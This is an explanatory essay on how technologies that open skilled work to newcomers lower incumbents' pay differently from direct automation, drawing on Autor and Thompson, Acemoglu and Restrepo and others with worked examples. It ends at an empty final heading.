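# How wages fall when technology lets many more people do skilled work

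## What does it mean for technology to open skilled work to more people?

To drive a black cab in London, a person must pass a test called the Knowledge, which dates from 1865. Candidates learn 320 routes, about 6,000 places of interest and the streets within six miles of Charing Cross, and take a series of exams. According to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025), the average candidate took three years to finish in 2025, down from more than five in 2020. A driver without this training can now follow a phone's directions to a street they have never heard of.

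The driver still drives the car, but the phone supplies the part of the job that took years to learn, so far more people can do a passable version of the work. This is an example of easier entry, in which a technology lowers the skill a job requires so that more people can do it. Drivers who were already in the trade when the phone arrived are incumbents, and those who can do the job only because of the phone are newcomers. Direct automation, such as a driverless taxi, is a different process in which a technology does a task in place of workers, so customers and employers want fewer hours of their work.

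Public debate about technology and work focuses mostly on direct automation and the number of jobs. But when technology makes skilled work easier to enter, people already doing that work can lose a good deal of income even if the number of jobs stays the same or rises. The reason lies in what made up their pay.

### Why skilled work pays more

Expertise is the ability to do tasks that most people cannot do without training or certification. Work does not pay well just because it is useful. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare two American jobs that both consist of preventing collisions. School crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and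 then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Controllers could fill in if schools ran short of guards, but guards could not do a controller's job without that training.

Some of the controller's extra pay compensates for those years. Adam Smith likened an educated worker to an expensive machine, which has to earn back its price, plus an ordinary profit, before it wears out. Friedman and Kuznets (1954), in *Incomes in the Professions and in Other Pursuits*, used the same comparison and tried to estimate how much extra American professionals of the 1930s had to earn. They assumed seven years of training at $500 a year in fees, books and equipment, and took an unskilled labourer's $750 a year as the alternative. On those assumptions, a professional had to earn at most 70 per cent more than other workers to come out even, and almost half of that was compensation for starting to earn later. The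 gap they observed, between people in the same community with the same number of years at work, was between 85 and 180 per cent. They called the 70 per cent a guess, and the data behind it were thin, but their method separates the part of skilled pay that compensates for training from the rest, which is mostly a scarcity premium, the part of a worker's pay that exists because few others can do the work.

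Friedman and Kuznets gave several reasons why high pay in the professions did not draw in enough people to eliminate the premium. Some people lacked the ability. Many more could not raise the money for training, since a student cannot pledge his future earning power as security for a loan the way a shopkeeper can pledge the shop. Labourers' children also usually lacked the contacts and knowledge of openings that professionals' children had. Friedman and Kuznets thought the shortage of people in a position to get training mattered more than any shortage of talent.

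The law can also keep people out of skilled work. Occupational licensing restricts certain work, such as medicine, dentistry and law, to people with an official permit. Scope-of-practice rules list the tasks a given profession may legally perform, such as which drugs a nurse may prescribe. New technology does not by itself change these rules. London still requires every black-cab driver to pass the Knowledge, a test of the city's streets, even though phones can now give directions. Technology that makes a job easy therefore opens it to more people only where the law, or a gap in the law, lets them in. How much licensing raises pay is a separate and disputed question.

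When a technology removes the need for training, workers who have already trained stand to lose because their skill is no longer scarce and because newcomers, who spent nothing on training, can accept pay too low to have repaid it. Smith compared a trained worker to an expensive machine, and in this case the machine has become obsolete before wearing out. A cabbie who qualified last spring has not yet recovered the cost of training, though one who qualified thirty years ago probably has.

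### One technology can do both

Automation and easier entry have distinct definitions but are harder to separate in practice, because easier entry often begins with a machine taking over a task. Satellite navigation automated the work of finding a route, which reduced the skill drivers needed. But someone still had to drive the whole journey, so this automation did not itself reduce the demand for drivers' hours.

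Acemoglu and colleagues call technologies of this sort "expertise-leveling". Their example is the pulse oximeter, a small device that reads the oxygen level in a patient's blood. Before it existed, one person drew the blood, a laboratory technician analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. With the device, a medical technician can do the whole job in moments. The oximeter counts as easier entry for that technician and presumably as direct automation for the laboratory, which has fewer samples to analyse.

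A technology can also open a trade to more people first and replace them later. The same paper describes a hypothetical tool for aircraft maintenance, a hard hat with cameras and sensors that guides an uncertified person through an inspection. Its developers hope eventually to replace that person with a robot. In the early years, the tool would let anyone who is good with their hands do the work, and later robots might do all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that qualified mechanics would lose pay even if the robots never succeeded and airlines hired more people, because airlines would stop paying for skills they no longer needed.

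Which effect dominates depends on which tasks the machine takes over. An expert task needs more expertise than the average task in the same occupation, and an inexpert task needs less, so the same task can be expert in one occupation and inexpert in another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is an inexpert task for a professor and an expert one for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads would therefore spare the professor a chore but take away the most skilled part of the assistant's job.

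*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats a loss of tasks as a fall in demand for an occupation's work, and a fall in the expertise it requires as a rise in the supply of people who can do it. Both can happen to one occupation at once. A rise in supply may also lead customers to regard workers as interchangeable and choose among them mainly by price, which is called commoditisation. Thompson, speaking to MIT Sloan for *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, described the result of satellite navigation as "a more commoditized taxi service".

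### What "compressed" wages are

Writers on this subject often say that technology compresses wages, but they mean different things. Labour economists usually mean that the gaps between wages narrow. Goldin and Margo, in *The Great Compression*, used the term for the 1940s, when American wages drew closer together across levels of education, experience, region and occupation. Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, explains "compressed" as "less unequal". In business commentary, the phrase can mean that pay is low or growing slowly. When Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote of companies "capturing AI productivity gains through wage compression", he meant slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI.

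The difference matters because a slowdown in wage growth that hit the lowest-paid workers hardest would be compression in Slok's sense, but it would widen pay gaps, the opposite of what Goldin and Margo mean by the word. Here, "wage compression" means a narrowing of pay gaps between workers, and "lower pay" means a fall in average pay.

When an occupation becomes easier to enter, its average pay can fall even if no incumbent earns less. Suppose ten drivers earn $20 an hour, and ten newcomers join them at $14. Average pay drops from $20 to $17, but the original drivers still earn $20, and the newcomers may be earning more than they did in their last jobs. The average would also fall if easier entry did reduce incumbents' pay, so only data that follow the same people over time can distinguish the two cases.

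### Reading the evidence

The effect on wages depends heavily on how buyers respond when a service gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a one per cent cut in taxi fares brings two per cent more rides, and passengers spend more on taxis in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they take only half a per cent more rides and spend less in total, so more drivers have to share less revenue.

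Most of the modern evidence comes from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose drivers in one city earn $20 an hour, and a year after a ride-hailing app arrives they earn $18. In a similar city without the app, pay rises from $20 to $21 over the same year. A before-and-after comparison gives an estimated loss of $2 an hour. Difference-in-differences gives $3, because it assumes that pay in the first city would also have risen by $1 without the app.

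The method assumes that the comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. It fails if the two groups were already diverging, or if the technology also affects the comparison group. *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (Axios, 2026) gives a current example. Electricians and construction workers score low on exposure to AI, but they are in heavy demand to build data centres, so the AI boom may be raising the wages used as the benchmark. The method also can't detect a change that affects everybody at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that its own research on unemployment has this limit. If unemployment had risen in parallel for all workers, its comparison would not have shown the rise as an effect of AI.

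Economists usually report such estimates in log points. A log point is one hundredth of a difference in natural logarithms, and for small changes it is almost the same as one per cent. In the example above, pay falls by 10.5 log points in the first city and rises by 4.9 in the second, so the estimated effect is minus 15.4 log points, or a loss of about 14 per cent. Log points are useful because, unlike percentages, they can be added. A doubling is plus 69 log points and a halving is minus 69, so the two cancel. For large differences, log points are no longer close to percentages. Goldin and Margo give the 1940 gap between white men at the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay as 1.414 in logarithms, or 141 log points, which means that the better-paid man earned about 4.1 times as much.

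AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. Anthropic's version starts with a public database that breaks about 800 American occupations into tasks. Each task has a rating for whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of the work. Anthropic then checks whether people use Claude for that task at work. It gives full weight to uses where the model does the whole task and half weight to uses where it assists a person, then averages across the occupation according to the time each task takes. If fully automated tasks took up half of an occupation's hours, assisted tasks took up 30 per cent and the rest were done without AI, the occupation would score roughly 0.65.

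What AI could do can differ widely from what people use it for. Authorising a repeat prescription is rated fully feasible for a language model, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Slok (2026), in *AI Exposure*, lists five exposure measures in current use, based on sources as varied as chat logs, expert opinion and job advertisements, and observes that they disagree most about the jobs that cause the most worry, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* goes further and calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurement, which seems a little harsh on those built from usage records. The scores have a more basic limitation for the study of easier entry, because they add up exposed tasks without distinguishing expert tasks from inexpert ones. One occupation could therefore become easier to enter while another with the same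 score becomes harder to enter.

### What is in dispute

We can't tell from these definitions what happens when a skilled occupation opens to more people. The earnings of those already in it might collapse, dip for a few years, or hold up because many more people buy the work once it is cheaper. Quality might suffer when people with less training do the work, unless the technology compensates for their lack of training. Professional bodies and unions might use the law to keep newcomers out, but it is not obvious that this protects their members' pay for long.

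*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares AI-assisted programming to satellite-guided driving as an example of technology lowering the barriers to skilled work. The comparison is plausible, but a phone that gives directions still leaves the driving to a person, whereas an AI system that helps a beginner write software may soon be able to write it alone. Newcomers therefore have a large stake in how long easier entry lasts before the work itself is automated.

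When technology opens skilled work to more people, consumers and newcomers have reason to welcome it, while workers already in the field have reason to fight it. Those workers don't oppose every new technology, though. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that Hollywood's screenwriters were glad of the word processor, which saved them hours without making their skill less scarce. They went on strike in 2023, when AI threatened to lower the price of that skill.

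## How does easier entry lower pay, and how does that differ from automation?

Easier entry lowers pay by increasing the number of workers in an occupation, while direct automation lowers it by reducing the work available to them.

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers who each earn $20 an hour. Let e be the elasticity of demand for their labour with respect to pay. Let n be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people offering to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. A technology can shift supply or demand. Let s be the rise in the number of people willing to work at the old pay, and d the rise in the amount of labour buyers want at the old pay, both in log points.

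If pay then changes by p log points, the number of people offering to work changes by s + n × p, and the number buyers want changes by d − e × p. Pay settles where the two are equal, which gives:

change in pay = (d − s) / (e + n)

change in jobs = (n × d + e × s) / (e + n)

The sum of the two is the change in the occupation's total earnings.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, derive formulas of the same form for the effect of AI on an occupation. They also make clear that s includes only people who become able to do the job and would choose it over their other options. A tool that let surgeons drive taxis, for example, would add almost nothing to the supply of drivers. Whether s is above zero depends on which tasks the machine takes over, the subject of Autor and Thompson's model.

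### Four cases

Suppose a tool lets newcomers into an occupation without making anyone faster. Supply rises by 30 log points, demand does not shift, and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1. Pay falls by 15 log points, to $17.21, and jobs rise by 15 log points, to 116. Total earnings stay at $2,000 an hour because, when the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers spend the same amount whatever the price.

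Suppose instead that a machine takes over part of the work, so buyers want 30 log points less labour at the old pay. Pay again falls by 15 log points, but this time the number of jobs also falls by 15 log points, to 86. Total earnings fall by 30 log points, to $1,482.

These two outcomes look much the same to an incumbent. Hourly pay is $17.21 in both. If incumbents and newcomers respond to pay in the same way, 14 of the original 100 leave in both, and the 86 who stay earn $1,482 in total. Easier entry also brings in 30 newcomers, who earn the other $518. This calculation assumes that people choose to leave. But an employer who automates may dismiss people instead of cutting everyone's pay, and a dismissed worker can lose far more than 14 per cent of their pay.

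Many tools that make a job easier to enter also make each worker more productive. Suppose everyone now produces 30 log points more per hour (about 35 per cent), labour is the only input, and competition forces firms to pass the saving on to customers. If hourly pay stays the same, the price falls by 30 log points and customers buy e × 30 log points more, where e is the price elasticity of demand. But each unit takes 30 log points less labour, so demand for labour shifts by (e − 1) × 30 log points.

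With an elasticity of 2, demand rises by 30 log points, just enough to employ all the newcomers. Pay stays at $20 and jobs grow to 135. Easier entry still deprives incumbents of a raise, because if the same tool had made them more productive without letting anyone else in, their pay would have risen by 10 log points, to $22.10. A before-and-after comparison would miss this loss.

With an elasticity of 0.5, demand for labour falls by 15 log points while supply rises by 30, and pay drops by 30 log points, to $14.82. Although 26 newcomers have replaced 26 incumbents, employment figures would not show this because the number of jobs is still 100.

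| | Demand elasticity | Hourly pay | Incumbents | Newcomers | Total earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | | $20.00 | 100 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Easier entry alone | 1 | $17.21 | 86 | 30 | $2,000 |
| Direct automation | 1 | $17.21 | 86 | 0 | $1,482 |
| Easier entry and higher productivity, elastic demand | 2 | $20.00 | 100 | 35 | $2,700 |
| Easier entry and higher productivity, inelastic demand | 0.5 | $14.82 | 74 | 26 | $1,482 |

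Elastic demand protects incumbents' pay only to the extent that the tool raises productivity. If the tool raised productivity by 10 log points and the supply of workers by 30, the elasticity of demand would have to be 4 for pay to hold. If only the supply of workers rose, pay would fall at any elasticity. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume an elasticity above 1, which is normal in models of this kind but rules out inelastic demand, under which incumbents lose most.

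### Where pay stops falling

These formulas work best for modest changes. For large changes, the level at which pay stops falling matters more, and that level differs sharply between easier entry and automation.

Newcomers who could earn $14 elsewhere won't usually do the work for less, unless they like it or value its hours. Easier entry by itself therefore pulls pay down towards $14 but not below it. This floor rises or falls with pay elsewhere. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, people leave low-paid service jobs for better-paid ones that AI has opened up, and pay in the jobs they left rises modestly because fewer people remain to do them. Automation elsewhere could lower the floor by pushing people out of the jobs that newcomers would otherwise have held.

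With automation, pay moves towards the cost of the machine. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) starts from the rule that a firm automates a task when a machine can produce the same output for less than a worker. If a machine can do an hour's work for $12, nobody can charge more than $12 to do that work by hand. Pay stops falling at $12 only as long as people are willing to work for that, and it falls further as machines get cheaper. Once the machine costs $3 an hour, people stop doing the task, and their pay depends on whatever tasks or other jobs remain. Incumbents can look at what ordinary jobs pay to get a rough idea of how far newcomers could push down their pay, but not of how far a machine could.

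### Who loses and who gains

Incumbents lose the most when they cannot move to other work. If nobody could leave or join in response to pay (n = 0), easier entry alone would cut pay by 30 log points instead of 15. In a second version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, where people need time to retrain, about 80 per cent of the long-run effect on pay gaps occurs within nine years, so a worker close to retirement might miss most of it.

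Newcomers gain the difference between the new pay and what they could earn elsewhere. Someone whose alternative pays $14 an hour would gain $3.21 an hour from easier entry alone. Customers gain from lower prices, and in these examples they gain most when incumbents lose most. With easier entry alone, the price falls by 14 per cent. When the tool also raises productivity, the price falls by 26 per cent if demand is elastic and by 45 per cent if demand is inelastic.

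All this assumes the tool is free. Suppose instead that its owner, perhaps a platform that also finds the customers, keeps the price customers pay where it was and takes the whole saving as a fee. Customers then buy no more than before, the work takes 26 per cent fewer hours, and more people compete to do it. Pay would fall to the newcomers' floor of $14, even if demand is elastic enough to have held it at $20 if the tool were free.

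Average pay is a poor guide to these gains and losses. It can fall because lower-paid newcomers join or because the best-paid people leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research on routine jobs in which technology reduced the reward for skill and the more skilled workers moved out. Automation can raise the average. If five people earn $30 and five earn $15, and a machine replaces three of the lower-paid, the average rises from $22.50 to $25.71 even though no one got a raise. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid part of this problem by tracking demographic groups instead of occupations, so a welder who loses his job and takes a worse one is still counted.

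### Can workers as a whole come out ahead?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that AI can open a job to more people even when engineers set out to copy a human skill. In their model, a job has two tasks, one that only skilled workers do well and one that anybody can do. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both. When AI takes over the skilled task, firms can hire anyone to do the other.

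The following example uses invented numbers but keeps to the assumptions of Agrawal and colleagues. There are 100 skilled workers and 200 others. A skilled worker produces $100 of output a day and earns at most that, while anyone can earn $60 elsewhere. If AI does the skilled task, each worker can spend the whole day on the common one, which would double output to $200. But they assume that splitting a job between a person and a machine wastes some effort. If that loss is 30 per cent, output is $140, and if the AI costs a fifth of that, $112 remains for the worker. The 200 newcomers go from $60 to $112. The incumbents lose their advantage over the newcomers but also earn $112, which is more than before.

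The result depends heavily on demand, and just as much on the price of the AI. The example assumes extremely elastic demand, since the sector's output rises from $10,000 to $42,000 a day without the price falling. If the AI's owner charged 57 per cent of output instead of 20, newcomers would keep about $60, no more than they could earn anyway. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to take the gains.

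Their model also allows for losses. If every worker is already skilled, there are no newcomers to benefit, and pay can fall when AI is costly or fits badly with the rest of the job. Skilled workers may even lose pay because of an AI system that no firm adopts, since being able to switch to it gives employers more bargaining power. A measure of AI exposure based on use would not capture this effect.

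The case for optimism is strongest where a scarce skill keeps many people from using their other abilities. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis. In 2021, the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and 3 million for registered nurses. Many of those nurses could do more if AI supplied the diagnosis and the law allowed it. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a British landscaper with poor literacy whose mentor used a language model to turn his rough notes into polite emails to clients. By contrast, computers and the internet did things that no person could do, yet they widened pay gaps because educated workers were best able to use them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it matters less whether a technology replaces or assists people than whose skills it replaces and whose it assists.

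Acemoglu and Restrepo's work gives reasons to doubt that such gains will outweigh the losses from displacement. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that firms assign to workers or machines. Leaving aside knock-on effects between groups of workers, they find that automation changes a group's average pay in three ways:

change in pay = (growth in output) / λ − (share of work lost) / λ − (pay premium in the lost jobs) × (share of work lost)

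Here λ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assume it is below 1. The first term is a gain, because demand for everyone's work rises as the economy gets richer. The second is the loss from having fewer tasks to do. The third arises because firms save most by automating jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract or a licence. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate this premium at about 35 per cent in the jobs that automation eliminated.

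Suppose λ is 0.5, machines take over a tenth of a group's work, and output grows by 3 per cent. Growth raises the group's average pay by 6 per cent, displacement lowers it by 20 per cent, and the loss of better-paid jobs lowers it by another 3.5 per cent, for a net fall of 17.5 per cent. Output would have to grow by nearly 12 per cent to keep the group's average pay from falling.

Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the rise in pay inequality between demographic groups to automation. Displacement is therefore a serious force, but this finding doesn't refute Agrawal and colleagues. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model fixes each group's ability at each task, so it rules out technology that lets a nurse do a diagnostician's work. The premium in the third term also excludes high pay for specialised skills, which easier entry erodes. The estimates measure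 how industrial robots and office software affected the demand for labour, and AI may have a different mix of effects.

Models that include both easier entry and automation reach different conclusions about wage inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that easier entry narrows pay gaps between occupations, but that productivity gains go mostly to the better paid and widen those gaps by more than easier entry narrows them. When they add displacement, it can increase inequality strongly or reduce it, depending on uncertain figures such as the price of AI services. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) also separate the simplification of tasks from automation, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that in their analysis lower-skilled workers' wages rise fastest. Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute much of the disagreement to productivity gains, which Althoff and Reichardt's model spreads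 roughly evenly across the wage range.

The policy argument is also unresolved. Acemoglu and colleagues hold that only technology that creates new expert tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Gans replied in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that after reading their paper he was not sure anyone knew what "pro-worker AI" was.

### Why replaceable workers earn less

Technology can also lower pay without bringing any new workers into an occupation, by making the existing ones easier to replace. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model what happens when output comes to depend less on who does the job. Workers still perform every task, which distinguishes this from automation. In some tasks the result depends on the worker's know-how, as when a barista makes coffee by hand. In others, which Fukui and colleagues call standardised, it depends on the firm's equipment.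 They write the output of a job as:

output = z^k × q^(1 − k)

Here k is the share of tasks the firm has standardised, z is the quality of its equipment, and q is how good the worker is at that job. If k is zero, a worker who is twice as good produces twice as much. If k is 0.5, the better worker produces 41 per cent more, and if k is 0.9, only 7 per cent more.

A firm with good equipment and a high k has little reason to wait for a strong candidate. It fills vacancies quickly, so losing a worker does it little harm, and it can offer lower pay without leaving posts empty for long. Output per worker rises while pay falls, and the firm keeps the difference. Workers find jobs more easily, but the jobs are worse. Fukui and colleagues quote a study of retail warehouses in which a system of spoken instructions cut training time from two or three weeks to two or three days.

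This could not happen in the four cases, which assume a competitive market where no employer has any power over pay. It can happen only if hiring takes time and the job still exists after the worker leaves, as a shop counter job does.

To estimate how large the effect might be, Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to American firms in 1980 and then let firms pay to standardise more of their work. They set the cost to reproduce the growth since then in the share of people who work for firms with at least 10,000 employees. In the model, those firms raise the standardised share of tasks from 50 to about 63 per cent, their output per worker rises by more than 25 per cent, and their wages fall by about 8 per cent. The pay premium at very large firms over very small ones shrinks from over 50 per cent to about 30. In reality it fell from almost 60 per cent to about 20, so the model accounts for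 a good part of the change. Under the rival explanation that the biggest firms simply became more productive, the premium should have grown.

Fukui and colleagues also cite surveys by an association of personnel managers, in which firms with more than 5,000 employees spent about a third as much on each hire as firms with fewer than 100. That fits their account, but the surveys covered only members who chose to reply, and large firms may spend less per hire for other reasons, such as being well known.

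Standardisation lowers workers' share of output when the most productive firms standardise and the rest do not. If all firms are alike and all of them standardise, the share stays the same, because someone whom McDonald's could easily replace could just as easily get a job at Burger King. In the model, workers are identical until they meet an employer, and then differ only in how well they happen to suit the job. Applying the argument to people who spent years acquiring a skill goes beyond this model. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) does so in a study of freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork.

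## Which tasks must a machine take over before an occupation opens up?

In 1980, the United States had 1.62 million accounting clerks, who earned $13.07 an hour on average, and 538,000 inventory clerks, who earned $14.30. By 2018, the number of accounting clerks had fallen to 1.11 million, but their pay had risen to $18.17 after inflation. The number of inventory clerks had grown to 1.48 million, and their pay had fallen to $12.43.

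Autor and Thompson open *Expertise* with accounting clerks and inventory clerks because computers took over routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand, while inventory clerks compiled stock lists and worked out prices. Someone who only counted the tasks a computer could do would have predicted much the same future for both jobs.

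Autor and Thompson look instead at the work that remained. Accounting clerks still had to resolve discrepancies and make decisions, which took specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do. Pay in other American occupations rose by about 20 log points over the period, so accounting clerks' pay rose by roughly 13 log points relative to everyone else's, and inventory clerks' pay fell by about 34 on the same measure.

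### The hardest remaining task

Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 by the expertise they need, and ranks workers on the same scale. A worker at 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Workers are spread evenly along the scale, so 40 per cent of them are at 0.6 or higher. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, are at the bottom. Any worker can do them, but in the model no machine can.

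An occupation is a bundle of generic tasks plus every expert task up to some highest point. One person has to do everything in the bundle that a machine doesn't do, and someone who can't do one of those tasks produces nothing. Machines start at the bottom of the ladder and climb. Let e be a worker's position, I the highest point machines have reached, and φ the hardest task in the occupation. The worker can do the job if:

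max(e, I) ≥ φ

In words, either the worker or the machine must be able to do the job's hardest task.

For example, if an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6 and half of its tasks are generic, 40 per cent of people qualify for it. When machines reach 0.3, they do a quarter of the work, but the same 40 per cent qualify. When machines reach 0.59, they do almost half of the work, and still nobody new qualifies. At 0.6 they take over the last expert task, and everyone qualifies. The share of tasks that machines have taken over is therefore a poor predictor of whether an occupation is about to open up.

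The same logic applies when machines take over tasks in some other order. If a job has three tasks, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, only a fifth of workers can do it. Automating the task at 0.8 opens the job to half of all workers, but automating only the other two lets in nobody new, because workers must still be able to do the hardest task.

### Why incumbents can lose while newcomers gain

Automating a task affects the people in an occupation in three ways. It displaces their labour from that task. It makes them more productive, because they can spread their day over fewer tasks. If a machine takes over a quarter of the tasks, for example, they have a third more time for each of the rest. It also makes the expertise behind the task redundant. Older models of automation, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's, cover the first two effects. Autor and Thompson add the third, and in their model it lowers pay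 only when the machine has taken over the last task that kept other people out.

As machines climb the ladder from 0.3 to 0.59, workers at 0.6 produce more and remain just as scarce, so their pay rises. When machines reach 0.6, these workers' pay suddenly drops to the level of every other job that anyone can do. They can't move up the ladder, because the jobs above theirs need expertise they don't have. Years of rising pay therefore don't show that a job is safe, since software that has been making a skilled worker more valuable may make the skill worthless by taking over one more task.

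The newcomers were already earning the wage for jobs that anyone can do. That wage rises as automation advances, partly because demand for all kinds of work grows with the economy's output, so the newcomers gain from the same advance that hurts the incumbents. In the model, automation always increases total output but never makes everybody better off, because each advance in automation destroys the value of somebody's expertise.

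The influx of newcomers is also temporary. As machines take over harder tasks, people gradually move from occupations that opened early to those that opened more recently, where machines do more of the work and each person produces more.

### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not come from pay or schooling, so they built one from vocabulary. Specialists coin short words for things they discuss often and other people seldom do. An economist says "elasticity" to a colleague but might use a dozen ordinary words to explain the idea to a stranger. A typical expert word is rare, and anyone who knows it can guess its field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is a weaker sign of expertise because it appears in law, medicine and literature.

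Let U be the number of times a word appears per million words of text, adjusted downwards if it appears in only a few subjects. Then:

expertise score of a word = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Autor and Thompson score each word by how rare it is in 60,000 samples of the texts that Americans read at school and college. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance", about a thousand times rarer, scores 69.5. They adjust scores that clash with a list of 3,000 words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds. A task's score is the average of its words' scores, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. They then rescale the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ. On this scale, a housekeeper's task "makes beds" scores −10.9, and a mechanic's task of reinstalling plumbing, electrical and rigging connections scores 9.1.

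The task descriptions come from two government catalogues, one from 1977 and one from 2018, which usually describe the same task in different words. To match them, Autor and Thompson used text embeddings, in which a language model converts each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. A 1977 task with no match in the same occupation in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 counts as added. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to decide how similar two descriptions had to be to count as a match.

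File clerks, for example, stopped punching data into cards and started typing it into computers. The tasks they lost were simpler than the rest of their work, which raised the occupation's expertise score by 0.23. The tasks they gained were simpler still, which lowered the score by 0.28, so the job became very slightly less expert overall.

Across 303 occupations, those requiring one standard deviation more expertise paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018. Part of that gap reflects education. Among occupations of the same broad type whose workers had similar schooling, the gap was 7 log points in 1980 and 12 in 2018. Autor and Thompson's later essay for general readers describes the range of 16 to 31 per cent as adjusted for education, but those figures are unadjusted.

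### What happened to pay and jobs

If the model is right about expertise, pay and employment should move in opposite directions when a job comes to require more or less expertise, and in the same direction when it gains or loses tasks without a change in the expertise it requires. The table gives Autor and Thompson's estimates of the change per decade in log points, comparing occupations of the same broad type, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

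| Change in the occupation over a decade | Hourly pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 (0.5) | −5.1 (2.0) |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 per cent | +3.3 (1.2) | +14.3 (5.2) |

The signs are as the model predicts, and they match the earlier examples of easier entry and direct automation.

Autor and Thompson also separate the effect of losing old tasks from that of gaining new ones. Occupations became worse paid if they lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. Only the removal of tasks had a clear effect on employment. The estimate for added tasks has the sign the theory predicts, but its standard error is more than twice as large as the estimate itself. Since occupations become easier to enter mostly by losing tasks, this weak result is a bigger problem for the general theory than for its account of how occupations open up.

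Changes in expertise affected American pay and employment, but on their own they account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth. At the estimated rate, expertise would have to fall by almost two standard deviations to produce the 34 log points that inventory clerks lost relative to other workers, and most occupations changed far less than that. The two kinds of clerk illustrate the mechanism well, but they are extreme cases.

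The figures are also averages, which can fall because lower-paid newcomers arrive or because incumbents lose pay. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects and found signs of both, but could not estimate either precisely enough to be confident. Their results support the claim that occupations grow and pay less when they lose expert tasks, but don't establish how much pay any incumbent lost.

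### A test using routine tasks

A link between expertise and pay does not prove that expertise affects pay. Employers might, for instance, simplify a job because its pay is already falling. For a stronger test, Autor and Thompson relied on computers being especially good at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, sort every task by type, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 tasks they checked. Routine tasks made up half of the 1977 list and less than a third of the 2018 list. They accounted for 66 per cent of the tasks that disappeared and 17 per cent of the new ones.

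Autor and Thompson then calculated how expert each occupation would have become if it had lost all its routine tasks and nothing else had changed. This forecast uses only the 1977 task list, so later changes in pay could not have influenced it. Similar jobs can have very different forecasts. In 1980, accounting clerks out-earned 28 per cent of workers and payroll clerks out-earned 33 per cent. In lecture slides, Autor and Thompson forecast that expertise would rise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fall by about two for payroll clerks.

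Each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise was associated with 5.3 log points more pay growth (standard error 0.9), and the relationship was about equally strong among occupations predicted to lose expertise and those predicted to gain it. Economists had known since the 2000s that jobs heavy in routine tasks were shrinking, yet pay in them had often held up or risen. This result helps explain why. If computers removed the simple tasks from some of these jobs and the skilled tasks from others, pay should have risen in the first group and fallen in the second.

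The size of the effect is harder to explain. A predicted gain of one standard deviation led to a measured gain of only about 0.04. By the estimates in the table, that should have changed pay by 0.7 log points, about an eighth of the change that occurred. Matching two differently worded catalogues may produce so much noise that the main estimates are far too low. Or the forecast may also reflect other things that affected pay in these occupations, such as competition from imports, which would make the test weaker than it looks.

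The employment results depend on which occupations are in the sample. With all of them included, the forecast had no visible relationship with job growth. The relationship was strong, and in the expected direction, once Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. They left these out because in their model some generic work always remains for people, whereas machines and foreign competition took nearly all the work in these jobs. The theory therefore applies only where some work remains, and an occupation opens up only if the machine takes the hard tasks and leaves the easy ones.

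Warehouse work may be crossing that limit. Software and handheld scanners first took over tracking and calculation, which let many more people do the job. Amazon now plans to have robots do the work of more than half a million warehouse jobs. Autor and Thompson expect the jobs that survive to require more expertise again, and so to be better paid and scarcer.

### How well the assumptions hold

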